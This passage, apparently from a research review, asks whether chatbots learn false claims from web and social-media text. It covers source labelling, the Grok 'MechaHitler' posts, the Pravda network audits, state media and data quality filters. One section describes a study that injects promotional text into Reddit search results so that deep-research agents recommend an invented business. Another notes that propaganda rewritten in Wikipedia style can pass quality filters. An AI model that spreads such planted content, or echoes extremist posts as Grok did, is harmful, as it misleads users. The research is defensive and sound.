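These labels are also a crude guide to accuracy on a large platform. The label "www.reddit.com" covers both a carefully moderated science forum and a forum for conspiracy theories. A full address would usually distinguish them because it includes the subreddit's name. Full addresses averaged 56.8%, almost the same as site names, but Gao and colleagues didn't report results for individual platforms. Reddit's main site supplied only 0.063% of the documents in the corpus they used for most experiments.

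Two later studies used full addresses and a different web corpus. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The model trained with addresses matched the standard model's average score after only 60 billion tokens. This gain appeared when the prompt included five worked examples, and the average in that test rose from 46.7% to 47.8%. Without examples, the average was almost unchanged, at 46.9% versus 46.7%.

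They also tried MeCo's schedule, which labels only the first 90% of the training text, but saw no improvement. Their own successful version mixed labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training. They suggest that differences in data, models or test software might explain why they couldn't reproduce the earlier result. Two groups have now reported a speed-up from addresses, but it may depend on how models are trained and tested.

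*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that a detailed quality score could speed up training about as much as a web address, but a rougher score with only three levels didn't help. The score measured how educational a page was, not whether its claims were true. Both parts of the address contributed. The site's name alone raised the average from 46.7% to 47.2%, the rest of the address raised it to 46.9%, and the whole address raised it to 47.7%.

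A classifier could predict a document's quality rating more accurately from the activations of a model trained with addresses than from those of a standard model. This is some evidence that source labels help a model recognise quality. However, when the researchers instead put the same five blank tokens before every document, giving no information about its source, the average still rose to 47.1%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving the model a place to store its own estimate of the document's type.

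### Do the labels make answers more accurate?

Labels can also go into a prompt. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable web address for each of ten benchmarks, such as "www.factquizmaster.com" for a test of elementary science facts, and put it before the questions. The average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2% for the model trained with addresses, but by only 0.1 points for the standard model. On the science test, the quiz address raised the score by 0.4 points.

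The introduction to their paper attributes a gain of about six points on common-sense questions to this invented address, but the detailed results show that it came from adding the address of a real trivia site, "www.factmonster.com", in a separate test without worked examples. That address raised the score from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan's boards lowered it to 53.6%. The model had therefore linked addresses to different ways of answering, but a better score on common-sense questions isn't direct evidence of fewer false beliefs.

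TruthfulQA, one of the ten benchmarks that Gao and colleagues used, is the closest thing to a test of false beliefs in these three studies. They reported scores for models of several sizes trained on three web corpora, using prompts that contained no address.

| Parameters | Corpus | Standard training | Training with site names |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 600 million | DCLM | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 35.2% | 38.5% |
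| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 36.7% | 38.9% |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 32.0% | 39.5% |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 38.1% | 36.4% |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 35.2% | 35.0% |

The scores rose on all three corpora at 1.6 billion parameters but fell slightly at every other size. Using full addresses as labels also removed most of the gain on DCLM, leaving a score of 35.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance could account for some of these differences. Adding an invented fact-checking address to the prompt raised the TruthfulQA score by 1.6 points in the model trained with site names and by 1.9 points in the standard one, so that small improvement didn't depend on the labels in training.

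The two later studies used nine benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and language, and none was designed to detect popular misconceptions. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also had GPT-4o rate passages that their models wrote about health and history, but they reported only a combined score for correctness and three other qualities. These studies support using source labels to help a model learn more from the same text. Finding out whether labels also stop a model from repeating false claims from social media would require a test that tracks particular claims from the corpus to the model's answers.

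### Conflicting sources in a prompt

When a chatbot searches the web, it may retrieve a newspaper report and a social media post that contradict each other. The model often receives the name of each source too. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) studied how 13 open models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, handle such conflicts.

The researchers wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting statements about fictional people, places and other subjects. The statements in each pair were equally plausible and differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth. The prompt attributed each statement to an invented source, which could be a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media user. The researchers measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. They presented every pair in both orders because models often favour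 an answer based on its position.

All 13 models favoured a statement with any named source over one with no source. Overall, they ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, above named people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

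Since the sources were invented, the models can't have learned any source's track record. They must have acquired a general preference for certain types of source in training, but all 13 models had been through post-training, so the experiment can't show which stage produced it. It also doesn't show that models give less weight to social media posts during pretraining, when the text usually doesn't identify its source.

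The preference also doesn't show that the models can tell which source is accurate, because the birth dates were fictional and neither version was true. Favouring a government agency over an anonymous account is often sensible, but it leads to the wrong answer when the agency is mistaken or dishonest. When the researchers offered the option "Can't be answered", most of the models gave it little probability, even though the prompt didn't contain enough information to settle the conflict.

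Models could switch from a more credible source's claim to a less credible source's claim when the less credible one appeared more than once in the prompt. Several copies of the same rumour in search results might therefore outweigh one official statement. Schuster and colleagues reduced this effect by up to 79.2% with additional training, while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources.

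## When a chatbot repeats a falsehood, is its training data to blame?

A chatbot's false answer can come from pretraining, post-training, retrieval or the developer's instructions, and no one can tell which from the answer alone. But for several well-known incidents, the published evidence is enough to identify a likely origin.

### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google gave everyone in the United States access to AI Overviews, short answers that a language model writes from search results. One of them soon advised adding glue to pizza to keep the cheese on, advice that came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

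Google's explanation points to retrieval. According to *AI Overviews*, Google's blog post about the errors, the feature runs a search and the model writes an answer that the top results are supposed to support, rather than simply generating text from training data. Google attributed the glue advice to sarcastic or trolling posts on discussion forums. Another overview answered "How many rocks should I eat?" from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google called this a data void, a subject with little good material online.

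Later events fit this explanation. Fortune (2024) reported in June that the glue answer still sometimes appeared, and 9to5Google found that AI Overviews had begun taking it from news articles about the original mistake. Those articles were so recent that the system was almost certainly retrieving them rather than drawing on its training data. Google's fixes were also mostly changes to search, such as limiting the use of satire and posts by ordinary users. Training may still have contributed, because the model failed to recognise an obvious joke.

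### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, praised Hitler in replies to users and called itself "MechaHitler". News reports linked this to a change in its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. According to PBS, xAI had told Grok the weekend before to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The second instruction covered only claims that were "well substantiated". xAI removed it on the day of the posts, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

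xAI itself blamed other instructions, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'* (2025). A software update late on 7 July had reactivated some old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes, and identified three lines as responsible. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok followed the lead of earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones.

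By this account, the immediate causes were the instructions and the posts in the prompt. The evidence comes from xAI, but it is supported by the fact that the replies began within hours of the update. xAI doesn't seem to have considered the line about politically incorrect claims the main cause. Three days after removing it, the company had the same line in the prompt of its next model, Grok 4, as the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025) found in *Grok*.

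Musk put more of the blame on training. In a 12 July post reproduced by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the pretrained model that the chatbot is built on.

Training data and instructions can both be to blame. The researcher Solomon Messing said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a model that has seen such content in pretraining can mimic its style and substance. Pretraining probably made Grok's posts possible, but it doesn't explain why they began that morning, since the change xAI reported was to Grok's instructions.

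### Grok's searches for Musk's opinions

Soon after xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering. Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. Its visible reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject. After fetching 19 posts and 10 web pages, it answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of each side's arguments.

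The system prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy, and did not mention Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and that its reasoning led from there to Musk's posts. xAI confirmed on 15 July that this was roughly what had happened.

Grok therefore got Musk's posts through retrieval, but its tendency to search for them seems to have come from the trained model. Tim Kellogg, an AI architect quoted in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, also thought the behaviour was built into Grok's core and not caused by its prompt. It isn't known whether pretraining or post-training was responsible. xAI added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also said it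 was working on the underlying model, according to The Decoder (2025).

Those answers were opinions, but a similar search produced a false statement of fact. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its answer. Grok's earlier posts had become a source for its later answers. Willison documented that xAI responded by telling the model not to trust web pages or X posts about its identity.

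### The dispute over the Pravda network

The origin of a chatbot's false claim is harder to identify when the claim appears on many websites. The Pravda network consists of about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few human readers, so the non-profit suspects the network is meant to influence AI models, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming".

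NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in about a third of their answers. A second audit soon afterwards found a much lower rate. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues attributed chatbots' references to the network mainly to gaps in reliable coverage.

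| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Run on 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three prompt styles | 13 prompts, each entered four times in two countries |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 56 answers (12%) | 34 answers (8%) |

Differences in design could explain much of the gap. One of NewsGuard's three prompt styles imitated a user trying to generate misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. Another assumed the false claim was true and asked for details. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while the second audit counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard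 for using obscure prompts and not publishing the full set.

The second audit covered only 13 prompts in English on a single day, and repeating prompts provides less information than asking new ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, so the 5% average hides a large difference between products. In the tests from Switzerland, Grok-2 and Microsoft's Copilot each supported a false claim in two of 52 answers (3.8%), compared with seven of 52 for Gemini. These numbers are too small for a reliable ranking, and newer models have since replaced the versions tested. NewsGuard included Grok in its audit but did not publish separate results for each chatbot.

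Alyukov and colleagues based their explanation on which prompts led to Pravda links. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, five closely followed obscure stories found on Pravda sites, and three covered broad claims that major media had already debunked. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 links, the obscure stories produced the other 20, and the broad claims produced none. They argued that successful grooming would have produced links across all three types of prompt, whereas a data void would produce them only where better sources were missing.

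That pattern doesn't rule out grooming, because a campaign might succeed only on subjects that nobody else covers. The researchers considered this but thought the network was unlikely to be targeting such gaps, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. A link is also evidence of retrieval, so the small number of links is weak evidence of what the models learned in training.

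Most of the chatbots in both audits could search the web, and neither audit reported results with search switched off. Some of NewsGuard's examples clearly involved retrieval. One chatbot cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025 as evidence that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March, which left too little time for a developer to train a model on that article and release it.

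Other false answers are harder to trace to a source. About 151 of the 450 chatbot answers NewsGuard collected repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to a Pravda story, so at least 95 false answers had no such link. Two of the chatbots don't cite sources, which explains some of the missing links. The rest of these answers could have come from training or from other websites, since the Pravda network republishes claims that also circulate elsewhere.

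### Propaganda in a web archive

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for the network's articles in Common Crawl. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the entire archive held only 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

Training on archived copies from that site is therefore unlikely to explain NewsGuard's results from early 2025, although developers may have collected the same claims elsewhere. Newer models could have learned from many more of these articles. Even among the roughly two billion pages Common Crawl collects each month, 40,000 pages could matter for an obscure claim about Ukraine.

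DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model without post-training, had learned from propaganda. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its material, so the lab couldn't test whether it had learned from the Pravda articles. Instead, the lab gave the model the opening of an older propaganda article and checked whether it produced the rest.

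The model completed a January 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word. The article repeated a false claim about US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. The model did not reproduce any text from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. The lab concluded that a page in Common Crawl isn't guaranteed to be used in training.

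A model can also reproduce an article without believing it. It can continue RT's text from the first sentence and still reject the claim when a user asks about it. A model could also learn a claim from many differently worded articles without memorising any of them. The evidence supports the conclusion that Llama's training data contained some state propaganda, but the lab did not measure how that propaganda affected answers to ordinary questions.

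### Reddit posts and AI search

A Reddit comment can influence an answer as soon as a search finds it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies this in programs that run many web searches and write a report with citations. It tests three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions across 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription.

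The researchers first looked for pages that kept appearing in the results. Sites with user-generated content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17 to 23% of the retrieved URLs, and more than half of those were on Reddit. The same page often came up for different questions on a topic, so a single comment could reach many users.

The researchers used software to intercept the search results and add about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the short extract from a page. They did not post anything on the real sites. In one example, they added a sentence to a Reddit result recommending a fictional restaurant, Sol Azteca. When asked for the best Mexican food near Austin, Co-STORM included the restaurant in a report and cited the Reddit page.

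When the researchers altered one page per topic, Co-STORM retrieved that page in 60.6% of runs, and 30.7% of all its reports mentioned the invented name. No report from any system mentioned it unless the system had retrieved the altered text. The researchers changed only the search results and did no training, so the name must have come from retrieval.

Even when the systems received whole Reddit threads, in which the added words made up at most 4% of the text, 30 to 53% of the reports exposed to those words mentioned the invented name. The effect depended on the subject. Alternatives to a roadside assistance service were easy to promote, while an unknown cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30% of the reports exposed to it. The team suggests that the model may have been more sceptical of the cryptocurrency.

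These rates are not estimates for AI search in general, because the researchers chose topics where people often consult online communities and manipulation could be profitable, and a small model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the reports. They did not attack commercial systems, because that would have required posting falsehoods on the live web.

When two commercial systems answered the same 176 questions, user-written content supplied 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of 748 (0.4%) from OpenAI's Deep Research. The difference could come from how the systems search, choose sources or decide what to cite, so it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on less Reddit text than Google did. Press reports in October 2025 that ChatGPT had come to rely less on Reddit were also based on citations.

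Moderators have already found attempts at this kind of manipulation. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a thread about cholesterol on a Reddit forum for biohackers. The thread's author later added a link to a health-tracking app, and the forum's moderator deleted the thread because he or she believed the app's creators were behind it. Deleting a post keeps it out of later searches once the search index has updated. Blocking all user-written pages stopped the attack in the experiments but also made the reports worse.

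### From state media to chatbot answers

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the fullest attempt to link a training corpus to the answers of deployed chatbots. It concerns government-controlled news and combines six studies. The researchers began by searching CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus derived largely from Common Crawl, for word sequences that also appear in Chinese state-coordinated media.

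About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, making them about 41 times as common as documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Much of this text had probably spread beyond official outlets. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages.

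The team then tested whether commercial models had learned from similar text. They gave each model the first half of a distinctive phrase and checked whether its continuation resembled the second half. The models completed 3 to 10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases from general Chinese web text. This is good evidence that the developers' training data contained such material, but it doesn't show that this material affected the models' answers to political questions.

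The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. Scripted news had a stronger effect than other state media, and both had a stronger effect than general Chinese web text, so the change wasn't just a result of training on more Chinese.

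Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers, gives an example. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After the extra training, it answered no and described China as a democratic country. The researchers advise caution about this experiment because recently added documents tend to influence a model more than earlier ones.

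Next, the researchers asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of comparisons. The results were close to chance for prompts unrelated to China, which makes it less likely that the model simply wrote more positively in Chinese.

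The last study covered 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. In countries with less press freedom, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the country's own language than in English. Messing (2026), one of the paper's co-authors, repeated the main tests on recent models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this difference across 38 countries. All the recent models, including versions of Grok, Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, still answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese.

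Messing also reports that newer models complete many more of the state media phrases. Part of that increase may come from changes to the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The scoring accepted a match anywhere in the answer, so longer answers had more chances to match.

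The researchers say that none of their studies is decisive alone, but that together they make a compelling case. The evidence is weakest on the link between the corpus and the commercial models, because the researchers controlled only the open model's training. Post-training could also differ between languages, for example if the people who rate answers in each language have different political views. The studies mostly measured how favourable an answer was, not whether it was true, and they concerned state media instead of social platforms. They still provide much stronger evidence about training than an audit that only counts false answers.

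### Testing with search switched off

An outside audit can measure how often a chatbot repeats a false claim, and users need to know this regardless of the cause. Testers would have to change one possible cause at a time to find out whether the model learned the claim in training.

In one of its questions, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Trump's social network, Truth Social. He had not, but six of them said he had. A tester could put the question to the same version of a model with search on and with search off, many times and in several wordings. If the false answer disappeared with search off, retrieval would be the likely cause. If it remained, the tester could remove the developer's instructions, where possible, and ask again.

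The question also assumes that there was a ban, so a model might agree without having encountered the claim. To check, the tester could ask about an equally plausible ban that nobody has reported. Suppose a chatbot repeats the Truth Social claim in 30% of answers with search and 5% without it, and accepts the invented ban in 4% without search. Search would then account for most of the false answers, while the claim's presence in the training data might account for about one percentage point.

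Even this test would not separate the causes perfectly. Without search, a chatbot may refuse to discuss recent events, which could hide a false belief. The version available to testers may also differ from the one in the public app. What a model learned in training also affects how it handles a retrieved page, so the two causes can act together. A tester could check for this by saving the pages from a search and repeating the question with the suspect page removed.

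To tell whether a falsehood came from pretraining or post-training, researchers would also need the model from before post-training, which developers of large models rarely release. DFRLab chose a Llama model that was about two generations old partly for this reason. With most commercial chatbots, outsiders may be able to show that a false answer doesn't depend on search, but only the developer can check which stage of training produced it.

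## Do quality filters remove false claims?

Developers can stop a model from learning a falsehood in pretraining by keeping that falsehood out of the corpus. They already discard most of the web text they collect. Many score every document with a small model called a quality classifier and drop the low-scoring ones. This filtering raises scores on knowledge tests, but the classifiers respond mainly to a document's style and topic rather than the accuracy of its claims.

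### How DCLM's classifier works

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) documented one influential filter in detail in *DataComp-LM*. They began with 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and ended with a 3.8-trillion-token training set called DCLM-Baseline.

Before the classifier runs, simple rules remove unusable pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses DCLM's rules, which drop very short and very long documents, pages with too few letters and numbers, and repetitive pages. Together with a list of blocked web addresses and a test for English, the rules cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion. Like Dolma's Reddit filters, these rules don't check whether claims are true.

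To train the classifier, Li and colleagues collected 200,000 examples of good text. Half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers. The other half came from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For each question, they took only the highest-voted answer, and only if its vote score was at least five and the thread had at least three comments. For contrast, they took 200,000 random web pages that had passed the simple rules.

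Li and colleagues then trained fastText, a fast and simple text classifier, to tell the two groups apart by their words and pairs of neighbouring words. They used it to estimate the probability that each remaining page belonged with the good examples, and kept the 10% of pages that scored highest.

The classifier never receives the votes themselves. It learns the wording of answers that ELI5's readers liked, and pages from every other site then rank higher if their wording is similar. Votes on one platform thus help define quality for the whole web. (In the "brain rot" experiment, by contrast, high engagement marked a post as junk.)

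Reddit votes had a similar role in GPT-3. Longpre and colleagues note that its filter used WebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit, among its examples of good text. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on models for phones and other small devices, lists ELI5 among its classifier's good examples. It isn't clear how much ELI5's Reddit answers contribute, because Li and colleagues tested them only in combination with OpenHermes.

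### FineWeb-Edu's educational score

Another common method uses a language model's ratings instead of votes. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict those ratings. Running the smaller model on FineWeb, their collection of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, took 6,000 GPU hours. The pages that scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

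Developers still use this collection. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a recent language model, lists it in the model's training data and reports that the threshold of 3 removed about 92% of the original text. The score reflects how educational a page seems, and a clearly written page can still contain false claims.

### A false article and a true comment

Such a score could favour a false claim over a true one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a web page written in the style of an encyclopedia falsely states, "Habitual knuckle cracking is a recognised cause of arthritis. Repeated pressure changes gradually wear down the cartilage." On a forum page, someone correctly writes, "nah thats a myth lol, its just gas bubbles, ur joints r fine".

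FineWeb-Edu's classifier would probably rate the article higher because it reads like a textbook. If the article scored 3 and the forum page scored 1, the developer would train on the falsehood and discard the correction. DCLM's classifier might rate informal writing higher, since its examples of good text include Reddit answers, but the comment explains very little and might still score low. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that classifiers can remove good text written in dialect or everyday language.

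Correcting the article might not change its score much either. If an editor replaced "is a recognised cause" with "is not a cause", nearly all of the article's words and word pairs would stay the same.

The fate of one page matters less than how the filter changes the balance between the true and false versions across the corpus. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, analyse this with a simplified model whose answers follow the proportions of similar training examples. Let *p* be the true version's share before filtering. Let *r* be the fraction of false examples that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of true examples that it keeps. Their result implies that the true version's share after filtering is

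$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)r}$$

The earlier corpus had 700 true sentences about knuckles and 300 false ones. A filter that keeps 10% of each leaves 70 true and 30 false, so the true share stays at 0.7. If the filter keeps 10% of the true sentences but only 5% of the false ones, it leaves 70 true and 15 false, and the true share rises to 0.82. If it keeps 10% of the true sentences and 20% of the false ones, it leaves 70 true and 60 false, and the true share falls to 0.54. False sentences outnumber true ones once the filter keeps them at more than about 2.3 times the rate of true ones.

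There seem to be no measurements of *r* for rumours on social platforms, and *r* could plausibly be above or below 1. People who write carelessly may also be careless about facts, in which case a style filter would help. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (McElroy, de Oliveira and Brogly, 2025) found some support for a link between style and reputation. Its classifiers, trained on 194 language features of 1.4 million news articles, could distinguish articles on higher-rated websites from those on lower-rated ones.

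However, their labels came from expert ratings of 579 websites, not from checks on individual claims. A false story on a highly rated site therefore counted as high quality. Propaganda sites can also imitate professional news writing, which would tend to push *r* up.

### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style alone affects the scores. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and instructed a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from NVIDIA.

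All three classifiers gave the rewritten pages higher scores. The average rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and from just under 1.2 to about 1.6 with the other two. Between 5% and 7% of the pages originally scored 2 or less but passed the usual threshold of 3 after rewriting. For FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the paper's abstract puts this figure at about 7%, and its main text at 6%.

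The average score also rose in each of 26 subject areas. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could exploit this to get propaganda past a filter. Rewriting a false article with a chatbot takes little effort, and an organised campaign could do it more easily than the many forum users who correct false claims in passing could rewrite their corrections.

The researchers acknowledge that the automatic rewriting must have introduced some errors, and a clearer page may deserve a higher score for educational value. But better presentation doesn't make a false claim true, so the experiment still shows that a page can pass the filter without becoming more accurate.

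Part of the problem may be the ratings these classifiers learn from. Three people rated each of 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

### What a quality score measures

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*, examined classifiers that, like DCLM's, compare good examples with ordinary web text. An ideal classifier of this type gives a document *x* the score

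$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

The two probabilities are how likely the document is among the good examples and how likely it is in ordinary web text. A page four times as likely among the good examples as in ordinary web text scores 0.8, while one half as likely scores 0.33. Truth affects the score only if true documents differ from false ones in features the classifier can detect.

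Under this formula, a page can also score well by being unusual for the web, even if it isn't a typical good example. When Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on more strictly filtered text, scores on school science questions generally rose, but several of the models got worse at predicting the good examples. The researchers concluded that the filters work mostly by removing bad text, and that "quality" here is closer to similarity of style or subject.

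They also tested whether training on higher-scoring text made a model better at predicting lower-scoring text, which they would expect if the scores measured general quality. This happened when they created low-quality text by scrambling documents, but not consistently when they used the classifier's scores.

The classifier treats ordinary web pages as bad examples, so it can give low scores to good writing. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, rebuilt DCLM's classifier and examined the documents with the most extreme scores. Many documents with an estimated 0% chance of being high quality were well written and resembled news articles, including one about companies' donations during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many of the documents with an estimated 100% chance of being high quality were nonsense.

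Seo and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to associate news with the random web pages, where news is common, because the good examples were mostly questions and answers. OpenHermes also contains code and mathematics, which may explain why meaningless strings of symbols scored highly. Seo and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they reported selected cases without an overall error rate. If the bias against news is widespread, a filter could remove corrections to rumours about recent events, since these often appear in news articles. For example, it could remove an accurate report on the Australian bushfire charges and keep an older explanation of how bushfires start.

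### Effects on knowledge tests

There is strong evidence that filtering improves test scores. Longpre and colleagues tested a classifier that Google had used for its PaLM and GLaM models, which took Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as its examples of good text. They used it to filter C4, the cleaned collection of Common Crawl pages, then trained and tested a model on each version, much as they had when removing whole sources from the Pile. The table compares each model's scores with those of a model pretrained on all of C4.

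| Text removed | Share of C4 left | Average | Biomedical | Academic | Books |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest-scoring | 91% | +2.5% | +6.1% | +6.4% | −2.2% |
| Lowest-scoring | 84% | +1.0% | +3.7% | −0.3% | −4.0% |
| Lowest-scoring | 73% | +1.2% | +1.8% | +1.0% | −3.5% |
| Lowest-scoring | 46% | +0.7% | +1.7% | +0.8% | −6.7% |
| Highest-scoring | 73% | −3.1% | −2.2% | −2.7% | +2.1% |

Of the two filtered versions that kept 73% of the corpus, the one without the lowest-scoring text raised average performance by 1.2%, while the one without the highest-scoring text lowered it by 3.1%, so the choice of text mattered. The mildest filter gave the best average. Every filter that removed low-scoring text hurt performance on questions about books, even though the classifier scored books highly. Quality filtering also made the models generate more toxic text.

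Li and colleagues found larger gains on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions on which guessing would give 25%. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 25.4% without their classifier and 29.2% with it. With better training settings, the scores were 25.5% and 38.3%. The score also depended on the examples of good text used to train the classifier. It was 27.0% with Wikipedia alone and 24.4% with Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit.

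Test questions in the training text don't seem to explain these gains. When Li and colleagues removed passages that matched MMLU questions and trained another model, it scored 52.7% on MMLU, up from 51.8%. FineWeb-Edu's filter also raised scores, from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

Filtering can improve a model's knowledge even if the filter does not distinguish true claims from false ones. Filtered text covers more of the topics that exams cover and contains fewer advertisements and lists of keywords. Seo and colleagues' filter selects documents using only how common their words are in the corpus. It raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on world-knowledge tests from 5.5 to 9.5, on a scale where guessing scores 0. A fastText classifier trained on Wikipedia and books raised the average to 6.7.

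None of these experiments measured how often a model repeats popular misconceptions. A filter could improve a model's biology score while leaving its answers about knuckle cracking unchanged, or making them worse.

### The case against filtering

Mohri and colleagues question whether developers will always need these filters. They randomly sampled about 670 million tokens from unfiltered Common Crawl text and made five filtered versions. Three used a single rule each: keep English, remove repetitive text, or require common English words. The fourth combined many such rules and kept 13% of the tokens. The fifth added deduplication and DCLM's classifier, and kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on every version, repeating the text many times in the longer runs.

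The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave better results than all five filtered versions. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which could have put it at an unfair disadvantage, but the unfiltered sample still gave better results in a second test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-filtered text.

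The main measure of success was loss, the average penalty for predicting the next token badly, on three collections of relatively clean text: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic articles. Three standard benchmarks gave noisier results with roughly the same pattern. Loss is an average over every token, so a model could predict ordinary text well and still get a few important facts wrong.

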